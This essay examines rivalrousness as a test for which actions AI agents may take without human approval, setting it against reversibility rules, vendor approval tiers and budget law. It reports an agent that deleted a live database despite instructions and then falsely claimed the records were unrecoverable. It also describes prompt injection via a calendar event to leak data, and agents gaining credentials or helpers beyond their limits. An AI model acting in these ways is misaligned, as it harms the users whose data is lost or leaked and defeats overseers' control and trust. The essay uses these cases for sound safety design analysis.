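# Rivalrousness as a criterion for delegating authority to AI agents

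## What a rivalrous action is and how it could decide an agent's authority

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as reading files, running code, sending messages and placing orders. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, a term from the law of agency, which sets out the duties of people who act for others. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) extends that law to software, so that an agent that exceeds what its principal delegated does wrong even if nothing stopped it. In practice, the limits are set by permissions, which let a program perform a given operation on a given object. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that permissions fit agents badly because the user states only a goal, and the agent then chooses the operations, their order and when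 to stop. Someone still has to decide which actions an agent may take alone and which it must refer to a person.

Rivalrousness is one proposed criterion for deciding what an AI agent may do without asking. An action is rivalrous when it uses or blocks a good that other people want and that cannot serve them all. Under the proposal, an agent could read a public web page without asking, because the page stays the same for everyone else. It would have to ask before booking the only large meeting room at an hour when another team wants it, because that team could then not use the room.

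### Rival goods

A rivalrous good is one that leaves less for others when one party uses it. In an unpublished draft of 1959, Paul Samuelson gave the example of a loaf of bread, which nobody else can eat once one person has eaten it. The concept comes from public finance, the branch of economics that deals with taxes and public spending. In 1954 Samuelson had described a class of goods for which one person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". In 1969 Richard Musgrave named this property non-rivalness and distinguished it from whether a supplier can keep out people who do not pay, a property that economists had tended to confuse with it. Desmarais-Tremblay traces the two men's long argument over which property mattered more in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*.

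The same draft has an example that bears more directly on permissions. A toll collector could stand on an uncrowded road, Samuelson wrote, but should he? Turning a driver away would leave no more road for anybody else. Musgrave resisted this for years and then accepted it. Making an agent ask before it acts is a toll of the same kind: the agent waits, a person spends a minute on the request, and if nobody else wanted the good, no other user gains from the delay. (The person may still catch a mistake, which is a separate reason for asking.)

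Few goods are fully rivalrous or fully non-rivalrous. The economist James Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called the definition of a purely collective good "highly restrictive". The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom replaced the yes-or-no distinction with subtractability of use, which runs from low to high. Subtractability is high for a groundwater basin or a fishery and low for a weather forecast.

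*Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) distinguishes a right of access to a shared resource, such as permission to enter a fishing ground, from a right of withdrawal, such as permission to take fish from it. The distinction carries over quite well to software. A login gives an agent access to a purchasing system. When the agent places an order, it withdraws money from a budget, and only that leaves colleagues with less. Developers have to build this distinction in deliberately. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, systems without it act up to the limit of what they can do, regardless of what anyone has permitted.

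Schlager and Ostrom add a right of management, the authority to decide how, when and where anyone may harvest. In the vocabulary of the proposal, the person, office or mechanism with that authority is the allocator, who decides between claimants. Claimants are all who have a recognised claim on the good, the principal included. (Schlager and Ostrom use "claimant" more narrowly, for users who also hold the right of management.)

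One of their cases comes close to deciding authority by rivalry. Off the island of Jambudwip, in the Bay of Bengal, fishing crews hang large bag nets between posts in the sea floor. By convention, a crew may set its net freely to the side of another crew's, but not directly in front of or behind it, because both crews would then lose catch. The convention is based on how one net affects another crew's catch, not on how dangerous a net is or how quickly someone could pull it up again.

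### From goods to actions

Economists classify goods, but an agent's authority has to attach to actions, and the same good can make one action rivalrous and another harmless. Suppose that R units of a good are available, that other claimants want D of them, and that the agent takes c. Without the agent, unmet demand is max(0, D − R), which is whatever the others want beyond the supply, or zero if there is enough. With the agent it is max(0, D + c − R). Displacement is the amount of other people's demand that goes unmet because of the action, so it is the difference between these:

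displacement = max(0, D + c − R) − max(0, D − R)

Take an office with 10 spare laptops, of which an agent reserves 3 for a training course.

| Others want | Unmet if the agent takes none | Unmet if the agent takes 3 | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

In the last row, five requests go unmet. Two of them would have gone unmet anyway, so subtracting them leaves the agent responsible for three.

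Displacement can be written more simply using slack, the capacity left after meeting everyone else's present demand, or max(0, R − D). As long as the agent takes no more than exists, displacement equals max(0, c − slack). If others want 5 of the 10 laptops, the slack is 5 and the agent can take its 3 without displacing anyone. If they want 9, the slack is 1 and the agent takes two that others want.

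The laptops and the agent's request are the same in every row. Whether an action is rivalrous therefore depends on the situation, so a list of allowed operations written in advance cannot record it.

The displacement figure also depends on whose claims count towards D, which has to be decided before D is calculated. If the office counts only the marketing department, D may be 5 and the reservation harmless; if it counts the whole company, D may be 9. Contractors may want laptops but have no recognised claim to one. The count should also include the principal, who may have meant the three laptops reserved for the course to go to new staff. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a formal treatment of resource allocation among agents, separates the party that controls a resource from the set of parties its allocation affects, and a party can act in the model without belonging to that set. An allocator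 who leaves too many affected parties out of the set will get displacement figures of zero that are correct for the parties counted but useless. The figure also doesn't measure how badly anyone needed a laptop.

### The rivalry rule, weak and strong

Under the rivalry rule, an agent may act alone if it displaces nobody or stays within its share. Otherwise it must go to the allocator. A share is an amount that the allocator has assigned in advance and that the agent may use without asking again. An agent with a share of 3 laptops may take them even on a day when others want 12. This displaces three requests, but the rule allows it because the allocator, rather than the agent, has already decided who goes without.

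The rule is the only test in its strong form. In its weak form, the agent must also meet any other requirements its principal sets, such as those on security or legality.

The strong form is simple, but it fails on a fairly ordinary case. Suppose an agent posts a confidential customer list on a public site. Everyone who had the list still has it, so the action displaces nobody, and under the strong form the agent needed nobody's permission. A defender could reply that secrecy is itself a good and that the leak used it up. But if privacy, reputation and safety all count as goods that an action can use up, "displaces nobody" comes to mean "harms nobody", and the agent again has to estimate harm in general.

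The weak form has a milder difficulty. If an agent must pass every test to act without approval, an extra test can only produce more requests for approval. Yet much of the rule's appeal lies in letting agents proceed with actions that deprive nobody of anything. To get that benefit, a principal would have to let the rivalry test override some other test, and specify which one and when.

### Reversibility and risk

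The tests now in common use are based on reversibility or risk tiers rather than rivalrousness. A reversibility rule gives an agent more freedom the more easily its action can be undone. Risk tiers group actions or systems by possible harm and set a fixed level of control for each group. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a typical reversibility rule, with tighter control over irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, than over reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

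Whether an action is reversible is independent of whether it is rivalrous, as four office actions show. Drafting an email is reversible and displaces nobody. Sending it to a customer is irreversible but still displaces nobody, apart from taking a minute of the customer's attention. Booking the only large meeting room when another team wants it is reversible until the meeting starts, but it displaces the other team for as long as the booking stands. Spending the last of a shared travel budget on a non-refundable fare is irreversible and displaces whoever meant to travel next.

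A reversibility rule would let the agent book the room freely but require it to ask before sending the email. The rivalry rule would do the opposite. The reversibility rule doesn't account for the time others go without the room. The agent can cancel its booking at five to three, but a team that gave up at noon and postponed its meeting has already lost that time. An email to the wrong customer can do real damage even though its displacement is zero, so the rivalry rule would miss it. This is another reason to prefer the weak form.

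Which risk tier each of these four actions falls into depends on who drew up the tiers. A tier scheme could count displacement as a harm, but that would be awkward because a tier normally applies to a type of action, and the displacement an action causes changes from hour to hour with demand.

### Precedents in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, met a version of this problem some years earlier. A reward for reaching a goal contains nothing about what the program breaks on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried a penalty for making states of the world unreachable. The program receives its task reward minus β times a measure of how far the world has moved from some baseline, where β sets how much such changes matter.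 Their preferred measure averages, over all N possible states s, the loss in how readily the program can reach s:

(1/N) Σ max(ρ(baseline, s) − ρ(now, s), 0)

where ρ is ease of reach, from 0 for never to 1 for at once. The aim is a program that walks round a vase, because the detour costs little, but still breaks eggs when its task is an omelette and the reward outweighs the penalty.

One of their experiments shows that reversibility can be a misleading guide. In a small grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The program's only task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, the relative-reachability penalty led programs to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. This deprived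 the person of a meal, and the programs scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. Programs with no penalty scored 0.8. The fault disappeared when the researchers changed the baseline to what would have happened had the program done nothing. Displacement uses the same comparison, since it subtracts the demand that would have gone unmet anyway.

Reachability in that work means the program's own ability to get from one state to another. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) also considers the prospects of others. In its main test world, two agents must each make a box in a factory that needs a key, and there is only one key. The first agent's reward includes the second agent's reward multiplied by a "caring coefficient", α. In the version where both agents move at once, when α is near zero, the first agent makes its box and leaves with the key. It scores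 −24, and the second agent, which cannot finish, scores −123. Returning the key on the way out lowers the first agent's score by one point and raises the second's by 90, to −33, so the first agent returns it once α passes 1/90. Above α = 1, the first agent waits and lets the second use the key first, and they score −33 and −25.

Returning the key raises the total from −147 to −58, so almost any regard for others favors returning it. The total is −58 no matter who goes first, and the choice of who does depends entirely on the number the researchers chose for α. Under the rivalry rule, an agent would take that kind of question to an allocator.

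Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe an agent that takes a tool from a shed, finishes with it early and carries it around for the rest of the shift. A displacement figure calculated when the agent takes the tool would miss the effect of keeping it. Suppose the agent reserves its 3 laptops in the morning, when others want 5, and by the afternoon they want 9. The reservation now displaces two requests, although the agent has taken no new action that anyone could check. The same problem applies to any hold, which sets aside some of a good before use so that others cannot take it until somebody uses or cancels the hold or it expires. An agent's authority to keep a good therefore needs rechecking as demand changes.

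This research has not produced a finished method. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a probability distribution over what others value, and they leave open where it would come from. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) identifies important unsolved problems with penalties of this kind, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner and colleagues, 2020) tells developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty". The rivalry rule needs less information than these methods. It uses a stock, a count of what others want, and a quantity, because it leaves the allocator to weigh one person's need against another's.

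### Near neighbours in access control

No published paper or standard appears to state the rivalry rule under any name. It is a proposal assembled from the parts above. The closest work is recent research on access control, where several groups have noticed that authority can run out. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats an agent's remaining budget as a "consumable authorization resource". Wei and Xiong point out that two agents, each with permission to make one purchase, will make two between them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the system check what remains and reserve it in one indivisible step, so that two agents cannot both reserve the last item.

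*Pollard* (2026), a control system for agents, makes the condition exact by letting a step go ahead only if the use so far, plus everything other steps have reserved, plus the step's own estimate, stays within the limit. If the limit is 10 laptops and none are in use, the agent's request for 3 passes whether others want 5, 9 or 12, as long as they have not reserved any yet. The condition protects the limit, but below the limit, allocation is first come, first served.

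Two broader lists of what should govern an agent's authority also leave out other people's demand. Tomašev and colleagues name eleven characteristics of a task, including cost and resource requirements, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) combines governed resources, value or risk limits, delegation rights, approval requirements and several other dimensions. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies property-rights theory to AI agents, but it does so to settle whether a platform may stop an account holder from letting an agent operate the account.

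### Whether every action is rivalrous

One objection is that every action uses some resource. Drafting an email takes electricity and processor time, and reading it takes a colleague's attention. If all of that counts, every action is rivalrous and the agent must ask before doing anything.

Most small uses of a shared good displace nobody, because they draw only on what others leave unused. An agent that runs for a second on a half-idle processor is like a driver on an uncrowded road. Where an action does displace others slightly, a principal can set a minimum threshold and have the agent ask for approval only above it.

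However, agents can easily bypass a threshold for single actions, even if nobody intends it. Suppose an agent needs permission only for actions that cost a dollar or more, and it draws on a team budget that colleagues want to use in full. It could make 5,000 calls at 20 cents each and take 1,000 dollars from them without ever asking. The threshold therefore has to apply to the total used over some period by all the agents that draw on the same good. But letting agents use up to that total without asking gives them a small share of the good, so someone with the authority to allocate it has to set the threshold.

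Demand for attention is harder to measure. People in an office can count the laptops and the requests for them, but they rarely know how much of a colleague's morning others want. Without D, the agent cannot compute displacement, so it can act alone only within whatever share the allocator has given it.

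## Approval tiers in agent frameworks

Today's approval schemes sort actions by how much harm they could do, whether they are reversible, and where their effects occur. A developer can usually judge all three in advance from the type of action, and does not have to work out what other people want.

### Amazon's three tiers

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts agent actions into three tiers. In the autonomous tier, an agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. In the notify tier, it also acts on its own, but the actions are medium-risk and an operator is notified. In the approve tier, high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit consent. AWS advises customers to write these tiers as policies in Cedar, a language for access rules, and to enforce them at a gateway that every action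 must pass through. The gateway blocks forbidden actions regardless of the agent's reasoning.

The approve tier joins its conditions with "or", so an irreversible action needs approval however small its risk. The tiers therefore give the same result as a reversibility rule in the earlier email and meeting room examples, unless someone has rated the booking's impact as medium or high.

A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, has a stricter baseline. Read-only operations run without human review, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external messages need stricter approval. The two pages differ on low-risk, reversible writes, such as adding a row to a table.

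On the same page, AWS tells developers to combine fixed properties of the operation with signals from the moment of the request, such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. These signals help to spot unusual behaviour rather than scarcity. A policy engine that takes the time of day as an input could also account for displacement by taking the number of free machines and the number that colleagues have requested, though AWS lists neither.

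AWS also allows standing grants, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later requests that match it go through. Developers should limit each grant to a specific command, form of parameters or resource. Unlike a share, a standing grant need not cap the total an agent can take, though both are decided in advance. An agent with a standing grant to reserve up to 3 laptops per request could reserve 3 every day until none remained.

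### The Texas table

In UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture for people who build their own agent systems, the lecturer sorts effects into five tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reading a code repository, inspecting logs | Automatic, with narrow credentials |
| Local reversible | Editing a working copy, running tests | Automatic, with a record of changes and a clean-up |
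| Shared reversible | Draft pull request (a proposed code change), object in a staging area | Notify, under a stable identity |
| External consequential | Email, grade, deployment | A person approves the exact effect |
| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data, replacing a root key | Two people, or an emergency procedure |

The "shared reversible" tier comes closest to a rivalry criterion, because it separates actions in a common space from actions in the agent's own. But "shared" here seems to mean that other people can see or reach the result. A draft pull request doesn't prevent anyone else from opening one. But if a company has only one staging server, where teams test software before release, an agent that loads its version there prevents colleagues from testing theirs. Both actions require the same notice, which only tells colleagues that they have lost the server. Under the rivalry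 rule, the agent could open the draft without notice, but would need the allocator's decision to use the server whenever somebody else wanted it.

The lecturer covers consumption separately, under operating-system isolation, which governs what running code can "see and consume". One of the tools is cgroups, a Linux feature that lets an administrator cap the share of processor time and memory that a group of programs can use. Ordinary computing therefore already controls displacement, but only for goods that an operating system can meter, which excludes travel budgets and meeting rooms.

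The lecture's approval method would suit the rivalry rule well. Each approval covers one exact effect, expires (after 15 minutes in the example), and holds only if the system rechecks the relevant facts just before acting. In the lecture, those facts include whether a quiz is still unpublished, and a developer could add the number of machines still free.

### Labels on tools

The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard through which AI applications call outside tools, defines four yes-or-no labels for those tools. The server that offers a tool attaches the labels, and the client, which is the application that runs the agent, reads them.

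- Read-only: the tool changes nothing. A client can skip the confirmation prompt.
- Destructive: the tool may do more than add things. A client can show a warning first.
- Idempotent: repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. A client can retry after a failure.
- Open-world: the tool deals with outside parties. A client can treat its output with suspicion.

If a server attaches no labels, all four default to the worst case. The labels are only hints, because a server can falsely label a tool read-only when it deletes files. The maintainers therefore say clients should distrust labels from servers they have no reason to trust, and rely on sandboxes and network controls for guarantees.

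Of these labels, idempotence is the most relevant to shared goods. If a reservation tool isn't labeled idempotent, it may take another 3 laptops each time the agent repeats the call. The missing label therefore shows a client that use can add up, but not whether anyone else wants a laptop. The destructive label is less helpful, because the maintainers advise marking additive operations as non-destructive, and that includes starting 50 machines.

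Developers have proposed more labels, such as for secrets, unsafe output and data sensitivity, but none of the proposals' titles mentions cost or shared use. An organisation could add a private field marking tools that draw on a shared pool, though off-the-shelf clients would ignore it. A fixed label also couldn't reflect changes in displacement between calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which sets the agenda for a group reviewing the labels, lists labels that change between calls as an open question.

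### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before doing anything except reading. A second mode also lets it edit files and run common file commands without asking. A planning mode lets it explore but not edit until the user approves a plan. Another mode restricts it to tools the user approved beforehand, and a bypass mode, meant for isolated machines, skips nearly all checks. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

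By default, the classifier blocks many specific actions, including sending sensitive data to outside parties, mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to production databases and the granting of access permissions. Several rules protect other users of the same systems. For example, the classifier blocks commands on a shared computing cluster that go beyond what the user named and affect other people's jobs, and it blocks wildcard deletions in shared scratch folders. These rules protect other people's existing jobs and files, but no listed rule covers an agent that submits a job so large that it leaves no room for the next person's.

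The classifier would also lack the numbers needed to apply such a rule. Claude Code strips command results from the requests it sends to the classifier, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the decision. If the agent has just checked the cluster and found four machines free, the classifier doesn't receive that number. Developers can supply it through a field for extra context.

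Users can also set an agent's share of a resource in plain words, for example by telling Claude Code to use no more than four machines. The classifier treats limits stated in conversation as grounds for blocking, but a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that set it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the user needs a hard guarantee. A deny rule can block a forbidden command, but it doesn't keep a running total, so it can't enforce a cap on the number of machines in use.

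OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a different arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. A sandbox limits what commands can do, and an approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval. In the standard setup, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but asks before writing elsewhere or using the network. It always asks before calling a tool labeled destructive. A user can send these requests to a reviewer model, which checks them for data theft, credential probing, lasting damage to security, and destructive actions.

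The reviewer sees only actions that already need approval. A command could occupy every processor core on a shared workstation for an afternoon without leaving the project folder or using the network. Codex would run it without asking for approval, and colleagues would find the machine unusable.

### DeepMind's eleven characteristics

In their framework, Tomašev and colleagues describe a task by its complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Criticality is how serious failure would be, and contextuality is how much background, including sensitive background, the task needs. Cost covers expenses such as fees and energy, while resource requirements are the computing equipment, tools, data access or human skills needed.

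Cost and resource requirements correspond to c in the displacement formula, but nothing in the list corresponds to R or D. Tomašev and colleagues want whoever delegates a task to check the available computing capacity and budget in real time, but the purpose is to choose a capable agent and keep the task running. They base permissions mainly on criticality and reversibility. Agents get standing permission for routine tasks that are not critical and are easy to reverse. In fields such as healthcare, agents get access only for the length of the task, with human approval where appropriate.

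Elsewhere, the framework lets a new task with higher priority take resources from one already running, and it treats an agent that deliberately exhausts computing power or overwhelms a shared service as an attacker. Neither provision covers an agent that takes all the capacity in good faith for a routine task, when the colleagues it displaces may have tasks of the same priority.

### Five actions under each scheme

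Suppose a company has prepaid for 100 cloud machines, and an agent with no assigned share wants 50 of them for a job. Colleagues want 70 machines during the day, so the job would leave them 20 short. At night they want only 20, so there are enough for everyone. The table applies the published wording of four schemes, and the strong form of the rivalry rule, to this job and four other actions.

| Action | Amazon's tiers | Texas table | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, standard setup | Strong rivalry rule |
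|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Delete a live database | Asks | Two people | Blocks by default | Asks | Runs |
| Email a secret | Asks | Asks | Blocks by default | Asks | Runs |
| Start the 50-machine job | Depends on rated impact | Probably notifies | No listed rule | Asks, for network access | Asks by day, runs at night |
| Open a free account that brings new access rights | Depends on rated impact | Unclear | No listed rule | Asks, for network access | Runs |

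The tool labels separate only reading (read-only) and deleting (destructive) from the other actions. Tools for sending an email, starting a cloud job and opening an account would probably all be labeled not read-only, not destructive, not idempotent and open-world.

The existing schemes fail to account for displacement in the case of the cloud job. Someone can stop the job at any time, it damages nothing, and the company has already paid for the machines. By most readings it is therefore low-risk and reversible, so under Amazon's tiers the agent starts it without approval, even at noon with 20 requests about to go unmet. A cautious administrator could move all large jobs to the approve tier, but then the agent would also wait for a person at night, while 80 of the 100 machines stood idle. A fixed tier is therefore wrong either at noon or at night. Codex asks for approval in both cases because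 the job needs the network, but its request doesn't show the approver how many colleagues want machines.

### Harm without displacement

The strong form gets the cloud job right and then lets the agent delete the database, email the secret and open the account.

The deletion has a well-known precedent. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, was on the ninth day of a project for SaaStr, a business-software community. The user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. According to UT Austin, the agent still ran a destructive command on the live database and erased records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely reported that nobody could restore them.

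A reversibility rule or any sensible risk tier would have required approval for the deletion. The strong rivalry rule would not have, since the agent took nothing that anyone else was waiting for. Under that rule, the deletion would even count as a slight benefit, because it freed disk space. Any of the three rules would have needed enforcement in code, because the freeze was only an instruction to a model that held working credentials for the live database. The false report is also a reason not to let an agent judge whether its own actions are reversible.

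The strong form of the rule fails even if, as a defender might argue, deleting the records displaced the colleagues who wanted them. An agent could still delete every backup the company has without displacing anyone, because nobody reads a backup on an ordinary day and present demand for it is therefore zero. The defender's argument also stretches the formula, which counts what an agent takes from a stock and not what it destroys.

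The rivalry rule fails for leaks, as it did for the customer list in the previous section, and a leak can also build up from steps that each look harmless. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send messages out. An attacker hides an instruction in the text, and the agent follows it and sends the data. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a demonstration in which the instruction was hidden in the description of a calendar event. Reading a calendar, opening a file and sending a message don't deprive anyone else of the use of anything, so the rivalry rule would not stop the sequence at any point.

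### Authority that arrives with a resource

Opening the free account is the hardest of the five actions because the existing schemes may miss it too. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when an agent acquires something that lets it do more. In the first example, an agent is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only computer. The price, order and receipt are correct, but the provider returns an administrator's credential with access to outside networks. In another, an agent is allowed one helper at a time but enrols four free ones under four aliases. In a third, the agent gets a refund, but the credential it bought keeps working.

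A simple reversibility rule also fails in the refund case. The purchase looks undone because the money is back in the budget, where colleagues can spend it, but the agent can still do everything the credential allows.

Zhu and Wang prove that no monitor can decide these cases soundly from the transaction alone if identical transactions can return different powers. The argument applies directly to displacement. Suppose two requests for a cloud machine have the same supply, demand from others and quantity, but one returns a machine that can read a single folder and the other a machine with a broad service identity. Displacement is equal, so any rule based only on displacement must treat the two requests alike, whatever its threshold.

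The proposed remedy is a second decision after the purchase. A broker quarantines whatever the provider returns, and a program reads the provider's own records to establish what the new resource can do. The agent may use the resource only if it and everything the agent already holds together stay within the task's limits. A limit can apply to a combination of powers, such as allowing an agent to read sensitive data or to publish, but not both.

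In tests on five kinds of resource, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang chose those sequences themselves. Their safety proofs assume that every acquisition passes through the broker and that the provider's records are authentic. An agent that bypassed the broker by signing up for an account in an ordinary web browser would escape the check.

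The strong form of the rivalry rule is therefore unsafe. Better measurement of supply and demand would not fix it, because the harm from deletions, leaks and new credentials does not come from scarcity. The weak form keeps the other checks and changes the result for only one of the five actions, the cloud job.

The weak form saves an approval only if it also overrides an existing check. It could plausibly override AWS's requirement that one reviewer approve low-risk writes. If an agent reserves three spare laptops that nobody else wants, the reviewer can still catch a wrong date, but that may not justify the interruption, since *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests. The override would have to exclude any action that returns a credential or another source of authority, because a free sign-up can also look like a low-risk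 write that displaces nobody.

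## Spending authority and access control in organisations

Organisations limit what their staff may do through access control and spending authority, which developed separately. Access control determines who may open a file, run a program or approve an order, usually regardless of how often they do so. Spending authority shrinks as people use it. An AI agent that places orders needs both permission to place them and authority to spend.

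### Permissions that never run out

Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a job, such as purchasing clerk, and assigns people to that job. Attribute-based access control tests each request against facts about the person, the object and the circumstances. A rule might let clerks approve orders of up to 5,000 dollars for their own department during working hours. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that roles alone cannot express changing conditions such as time or device type.

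Both methods descend from the access matrix, a table that lists what each user may do to each object. According to Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), a right in the matrix exists whether or not anyone is using it, and its holder may use it repeatedly until somebody revokes it. In their notation, a system lets subject s exercise right r on object o only if a test on the attributes of both succeeds:

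allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

If using a right doesn't change the attributes that an access check examines, the hundredth request gets the same result as the first. A clerk with a limit of 5,000 dollars per order can commit 100,000 dollars in an afternoon by approving twenty orders of 5,000 dollars, each of which passes the check.

Many organisations also use separation of duties, which requires different people to carry out different steps of a transaction. For example, the clerk who requests an order cannot approve it. This makes fraud harder because it would take two people, and the second person may also catch mistakes. But separation of duties does not limit total spending. An approver who checks only that each order is genuine can approve so many that the department runs out of money without anyone breaking a rule.

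### The Antideficiency Act

Under the Antideficiency Act, a US federal official's authority to spend depends on how much of a fund remains. The Act uses three terms. An appropriation is a law in which Congress provides money for a purpose. It gives an agency the power to make commitments that lead to payments now or later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, calls this power budget authority. An apportionment divides an appropriation, usually by quarter or project. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) apportions funds for most executive agencies. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, such as a signed contract.

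Section 1341 of title 31 of the US Code forbids officials to make or authorise an obligation or expenditure above the amount available in an appropriation or fund. It also forbids them to commit the government to pay before Congress has provided the money, unless another law allows it. Section 1517 also forbids them to exceed apportionments or the smaller limits that agencies set by regulation. Section 1514 requires agencies to have a control system that can establish who was responsible when a limit is exceeded.

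An official who breaks these rules can be suspended without pay or removed from office, and one who does so knowingly and wilfully can be fined, imprisoned or both. The agency head must immediately report every violation to the President and Congress, according to GAO's *Antideficiency Act*.

Suppose Congress appropriates $1.2 million to a research agency for the year, and OMB apportions $300,000 to each quarter. Under the agency's regulations, one laboratory may obligate up to $60,000 this quarter. It has already obligated $48,000 when a scientist asks for a $9,000 microscope.

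| Step | Reserved | Obligated | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 0 | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| Budget officer confirms the funds and reserves them | 9,000 | 48,000 | 3,000 |
| Contracting officer signs the order | 0 | 57,000 | 3,000 |
| Supplier delivers and bills 8,700 | 0 | 57,000 | 3,000 |
| Agency pays and releases the unused 300 | 0 | 56,700 | 3,300 |

The reservation holds the funds until the contracting officer signs the order. The agency then records the obligation with documentary evidence, as the U.S. Code's *Appropriation Accounting* (2012) chapter requires. Payment comes last and changes the free balance only because the bill was lower than expected.

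Suppose another scientist wants a 5,000-dollar freezer before the agency pays for the microscope. Only 3,000 dollars of the laboratory's limit is uncommitted, although counting only payments would suggest there is enough for the freezer. The order would exceed the limit by 2,000 dollars and violate section 1517, even if most of the annual appropriation is unspent. The contracting officer may not sign it, even though the officer's job and signing rights are the same as before the microscope order.

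A reversibility rule might allow the freezer order if the supplier accepts cancellations. A risk tier would probably allow it too, since a freezer is cheap and fairly harmless. The rivalry rule would send the request to the allocator, who could move money from another laboratory. The Act has the same effect as the rivalry rule. It bans making the obligation, even if cancelling the order later would return the money, and agencies must report violations of any amount.

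The Act is stricter than the rivalry rule in one respect. Suppose the agency's other laboratories have $40,000 unspent in the last week of the quarter and no present use for it. Buying the freezer would displace no current request, so the rivalry rule would let an agent place the order. The Act would still forbid it until someone with the authority raised the laboratory's limit.

The stricter rule makes sense because money left over in one quarter can usually be spent in the next, by people who have not yet asked for it. The displacement formula counts only present demand, so it leaves out their claims. For a good that keeps its value when unused, the allocator has to include later claims in D or hold agents to their shares. An idle meeting room is different because its empty hours cannot be saved for later.

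The Act also bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, even though unpaid work uses up no appropriation, so scarcity does not explain all of its rules. The traditional worry is that volunteers will later ask to be paid, leaving Congress with a cost it never approved. The ban has an exception for emergencies involving human life or property, so risk can override it. Among the violations agencies reported for fiscal 2024, GAO noted two that exceeded an apportionment and three that broke other statutory restrictions on spending. Federal practice therefore resembles the weak form of the rivalry rule.

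The US government shutdown of 2025 is an example of the available amount falling to zero. None of the twelve regular appropriations acts for the new fiscal year had passed by 1 October, and the shutdown lasted 42 full days by the Congressional Research Service's count. Federal employees kept their jobs and their places in the hierarchy, but most of their agencies' authority to commit money had lapsed. Work could continue where other funds remained, where a law authorised it, or where the emergency exception applied.

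A limit of this kind also depends on accurate records. In 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Department of Energy's budget documents listed "enacted" amounts for six offices that did not match what Congress had appropriated. E&E News' *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress* reports that GAO concluded the department should report a violation to the extent that it had obligated more than those appropriations. An agent that read its balance from an incorrect table could likewise overspend while passing every check.

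### What chief executives keep for themselves

Companies have more freedom than federal agencies to decide who controls money, so their practices offer a test of whether rivalry matters in practice. *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2015) uses a February 2006 survey of about 10,700 chief executives, of whom 11% replied. The main analysis covers 1,017 respondents who ran US-based firms, most of them private. They rated their role in five decisions on a scale from 1 (they decided alone) to 7 (they left the decision entirely to other managers).

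| Decision | Decides almost alone (1 or 2) | Leaves it almost entirely to others (6 or 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers and acquisitions | 46.5% | 4.7% |
| Mix of debt and equity | 39.5% | 4.7% |
| Payouts to shareholders | 38.7% | 3.6% |
| Dividing capital between divisions | 38.1% | 4.2% |
| Investment | 36.3% | 2.5% |

Capital allocation ranks fourth among the decisions that chief executives keep for themselves, which is evidence against the idea that rivalry between divisions determines what they keep. If it did, capital allocation should rank first, because a dollar given to one division is a dollar that another cannot have. Acquisitions rank first, but that is consistent with rivalry, since an acquisition can also use money that every division wanted.

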